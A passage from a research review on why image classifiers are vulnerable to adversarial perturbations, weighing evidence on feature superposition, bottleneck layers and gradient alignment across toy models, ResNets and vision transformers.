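For the interference account, researchers have changed the proposed cause directly, at least in toy models. Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Researchers varied how often each feature was active, from always to 10% of the time. When few features are active at once, a network can pack more of them into the same space. The researchers then attacked each network with a perturbation whose L2 norm was one tenth that of a typical input and measured how much this damaged its reconstruction.

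Vulnerability increased with the number of features per hidden dimension, except for a dip where the network arranged its features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Making features rarer also changes the inputs, which could affect robustness in other ways. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should make the networks harder to attack, because fewer units are active to transmit a perturbation.

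Gorton and Lewis also tested how adversarial training affects superposition. On the same kinds of data, it reduced the number of features per dimension, and in the pair of networks they examined closely, it halved the average overlap between features. But robust networks often withstood attacks better than their amount of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the overlapping features matters as well as their number.

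Stevinson and colleagues varied the number of classes while keeping the hidden layer the same width. Their artificial inputs contain evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Hidden dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
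| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The added difficulty of having more classes cannot explain these results. A network with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy, while one with only eight classes in two dimensions kept 11.1%. In a separate test with as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks produced an adversarial example. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to be perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not affect that class's inputs.

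They also report that the attacks matched the direction predicted by their theory, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network is linear and the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores. A gradient-based attack would follow that gradient whether or not the features overlapped.

### Bottlenecks in image classifiers

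Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of image classifiers, mainly vision transformers. They repeated the experiment with ResNet-50, which provides some direct evidence for the interference account in a convolutional network. For each successful attack, they compared the perturbation's effect on the scores of the uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, where the attacks on the transformer had an L-infinity budget of 2/255.

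| Width of the narrow layer | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: average overlap | ResNet-50: correlation with prediction | Transformer: accuracy | Transformer: accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 96.6% | 0.47 | 0.69 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 0.26 | 0.46 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 0.12 | 0.33 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

ResNet-50 remained accurate even with the narrowest layer, so a loss of accuracy cannot explain the higher correlations there. With 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.15 as the layer widened from 20 to 100. The overlaps help determine which other classes an attack disturbs in convolutional networks too, though much less when the layer is wide.

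The transformer results give less support to the idea that these overlaps make a network vulnerable. Between the narrowest and widest layers, average overlap fell from 0.61 to 0.12, nearly as much as in ResNet-50, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. As a share of ordinary accuracy, it fell from about 20% to 15%. Little avoidable overlap remained, since ten class directions have an overlap of 0.11 even when they are as far apart as possible.

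Accuracy on images with blur, noise or weather effects fell from 77.2% to 50.2% as the layer narrowed, while accuracy under attack was low throughout. Stevinson and colleagues conclude from these figures that adversarial vulnerability is not a general result of reduced capacity. That seems right, but the same figures suggest that overlap in the last layer isn't the main cause either. Features may still interfere in earlier layers, which this experiment doesn't control. The published results for ResNet-50 do not include accuracy under attack.

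Ordinary training can also compress representations without a narrow layer. In transformers trained with increasing weight decay, the number of principal components needed to capture 95% of the variance in the last representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between attacks and predictions rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay was one of the proposed remedies for leftover off-manifold slope, so it could reduce one source of vulnerability while increasing another.

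### Superposition in trained convolutional networks

Because nobody can count a large network's features directly, Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations by combining a few directions from a large learned dictionary. More superposition should make this reconstruction harder. They compared an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with versions trained adversarially at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of directions allowed per input, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. However, the paper lists layer widths of 256 to 2,048, which are those of the larger ResNet-50, so the networks may not have been ResNet-18s.

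The predictive-feature account offers another possible explanation for why robust networks are easier to reconstruct, though Gorton and Lewis can think of none. If adversarial training makes a network ignore faint patterns, its activations contain less detail for an autoencoder to reproduce. Superposition would then fall because the network represents fewer features, and the robustness could come from losing fragile features.

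They also counted how many dictionary directions were active for clean and attacked images. In the last stage of the network, an iterative attack raised the average from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. The interference account predicts an increase, but they did not compare the attacks with random noise of the same size. Noisy images might also activate many directions because they are unlike the images the autoencoder was trained on.

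The direct evidence from convolutional networks therefore shows that overlapping class directions shape attacks, but not how much vulnerability would disappear without superposition.

### Where robust networks' gradients point

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that adversarially trained networks have gradients with respect to the input that match human perception better than those of ordinary networks. Large adversarial perturbations against these robust networks tend to produce visible features of another class.

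Researchers use "alignment" for several properties. A gradient can resemble something a person recognises, point from one class's average image to another's, or lie mostly within the leading principal components. Mouton showed with an example of two noisy classes that the leading components need not contain any class information, so a gradient can have one of these properties without another.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that, for two classes with Gaussian distributions, the classifier's gradient turns towards the line between the class averages as the L2 adversary used in training gets stronger. Suppose, for example, that the averages differ by 1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.05. The best ordinary linear classifier divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. Its gradient therefore points almost entirely along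 the second coordinate, where an attacker can erase the difference between the averages with a change of 0.1. Robust training reduces the second weight, so the gradient turns towards the first coordinate, which accounts for most of the distance between the averages.

*Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training* (2020) cites earlier studies that found that the gradients of robust models align better with the preferential direction, and proposes a way to test whether the degree of alignment corresponds to robustness. The clearest evidence on principal components in a convolutional network is the CIFAR-10 profile from Li, Cheng and colleagues, in which adversarial training turned the gradient towards the leading components.

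Salvatore and colleagues found much weaker alignment in their accepted samples. Even in the most robust networks, the samples' leading principal components overlapped with those of natural images only slightly more than expected by chance. The two results are compatible, because Li's team measured gradients at real photographs, while Salvatore's team studied images that began as noise. Robust training may align a network's responses with image variation mainly near the training images.

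### Imposing alignment

If alignment causes robustness, increasing the alignment of a network's gradients should make it more robust even without adversarial training. Geyer, Bell and colleagues (2023) tested this on a simplified version of MNIST in *On The Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples*. They projected the digits onto 28 principal components, so they knew the on-manifold directions exactly, and trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 1,568 units.

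They added a penalty to the training loss,

α ‖g‖ / ‖Pg‖,

where g is the gradient with respect to the input, Pg is its projection onto the 28 components and α sets the strength of the penalty. The fraction is the norm ratio from the dimpled manifold measurements, with a minimum of 1 and a chance level of about √(784/28), or 5.3.

Adversarial training without the penalty increased alignment, and training with the penalty increased it slightly more. But adversarial training protected networks much better against both the one-step gradient-sign attack and an iterative attack, which suggests that alignment alone is not enough for robustness. The penalised networks resisted the one-step attack better than ordinary networks did, but they improved too little against the iterative attack for Geyer and colleagues to call them robust. The researchers write in their abstract that alignment improves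 robustness against gradient-based attacks, but they conclude in the paper that this does not hold for attacks that go beyond a linear approximation.

One likely reason is that the penalty applies only at the training images. The gradient can point along the manifold at an image but away from the manifold a short distance from that image. An iterative attack can follow this change in direction, while a one-step attack uses only the gradient at the image.

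The penalty also doesn't depend on the gradient's length, because multiplying g by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged. A shorter gradient, like that of Li's adversarially trained network, moves the boundary farther away whatever the gradient's direction. Geyer's penalty could rotate the gradient without shortening it, and so without providing this protection.

*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) reports that training networks to have gradients that look meaningful to people, without using any perturbed images, made them about as robust as adversarial training did. This method did better than adversarial training when data were scarce and for vision transformers trained from scratch. Adding the same objective to adversarial training also improved robustness.

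This is the strongest evidence that shaping gradients can protect a network, and it goes beyond correlation. But a training objective that shapes gradients may also change their length or the curvature of the boundary, so the protection may not come from alignment itself. The two experiments also imposed different targets, since a gradient can stay within a flat space of 28 components without showing what distinguishes one class from another.

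### Gradients along the path of an attack

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) warns against judging robustness from geometric measurements, but its evidence covers only a narrow group of them. Durgule trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST in three ways and recorded 20-step L-infinity attacks on 3,000 correctly classified images for each version.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, budget 0.1 | Accuracy under attack, budget 0.2 |
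|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The two adversarially trained networks had similar losses at the end of the recorded attacks, 0.388 and 0.440. We would expect this, because the attacks used a budget of 0.1, at which the two networks are about equally robust. Durgule instead contrasts the similar losses with the networks' accuracy at a budget of 0.2, where they differ by nearly 60 percentage points.

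Durgule measured the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive attack steps, which shows how steadily the attack moves in one direction. At the first step, the similarity averaged 0.758 for the network trained with a budget of 0.1 and 0.198 for the other network. The network with the less steady gradient was slightly more robust at the smaller budget and far more robust at the larger one. A steady gradient along the attack path is therefore a poor indicator of robustness in these networks.

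This kind of alignment has no direct connection to image variation, because a gradient can keep or change its direction from step to step whether it is on or off the manifold. Durgule's results therefore do not weaken the evidence about principal components, class averages or accepted sets, but they are a good reason to measure accuracy under attack alongside any geometric property.
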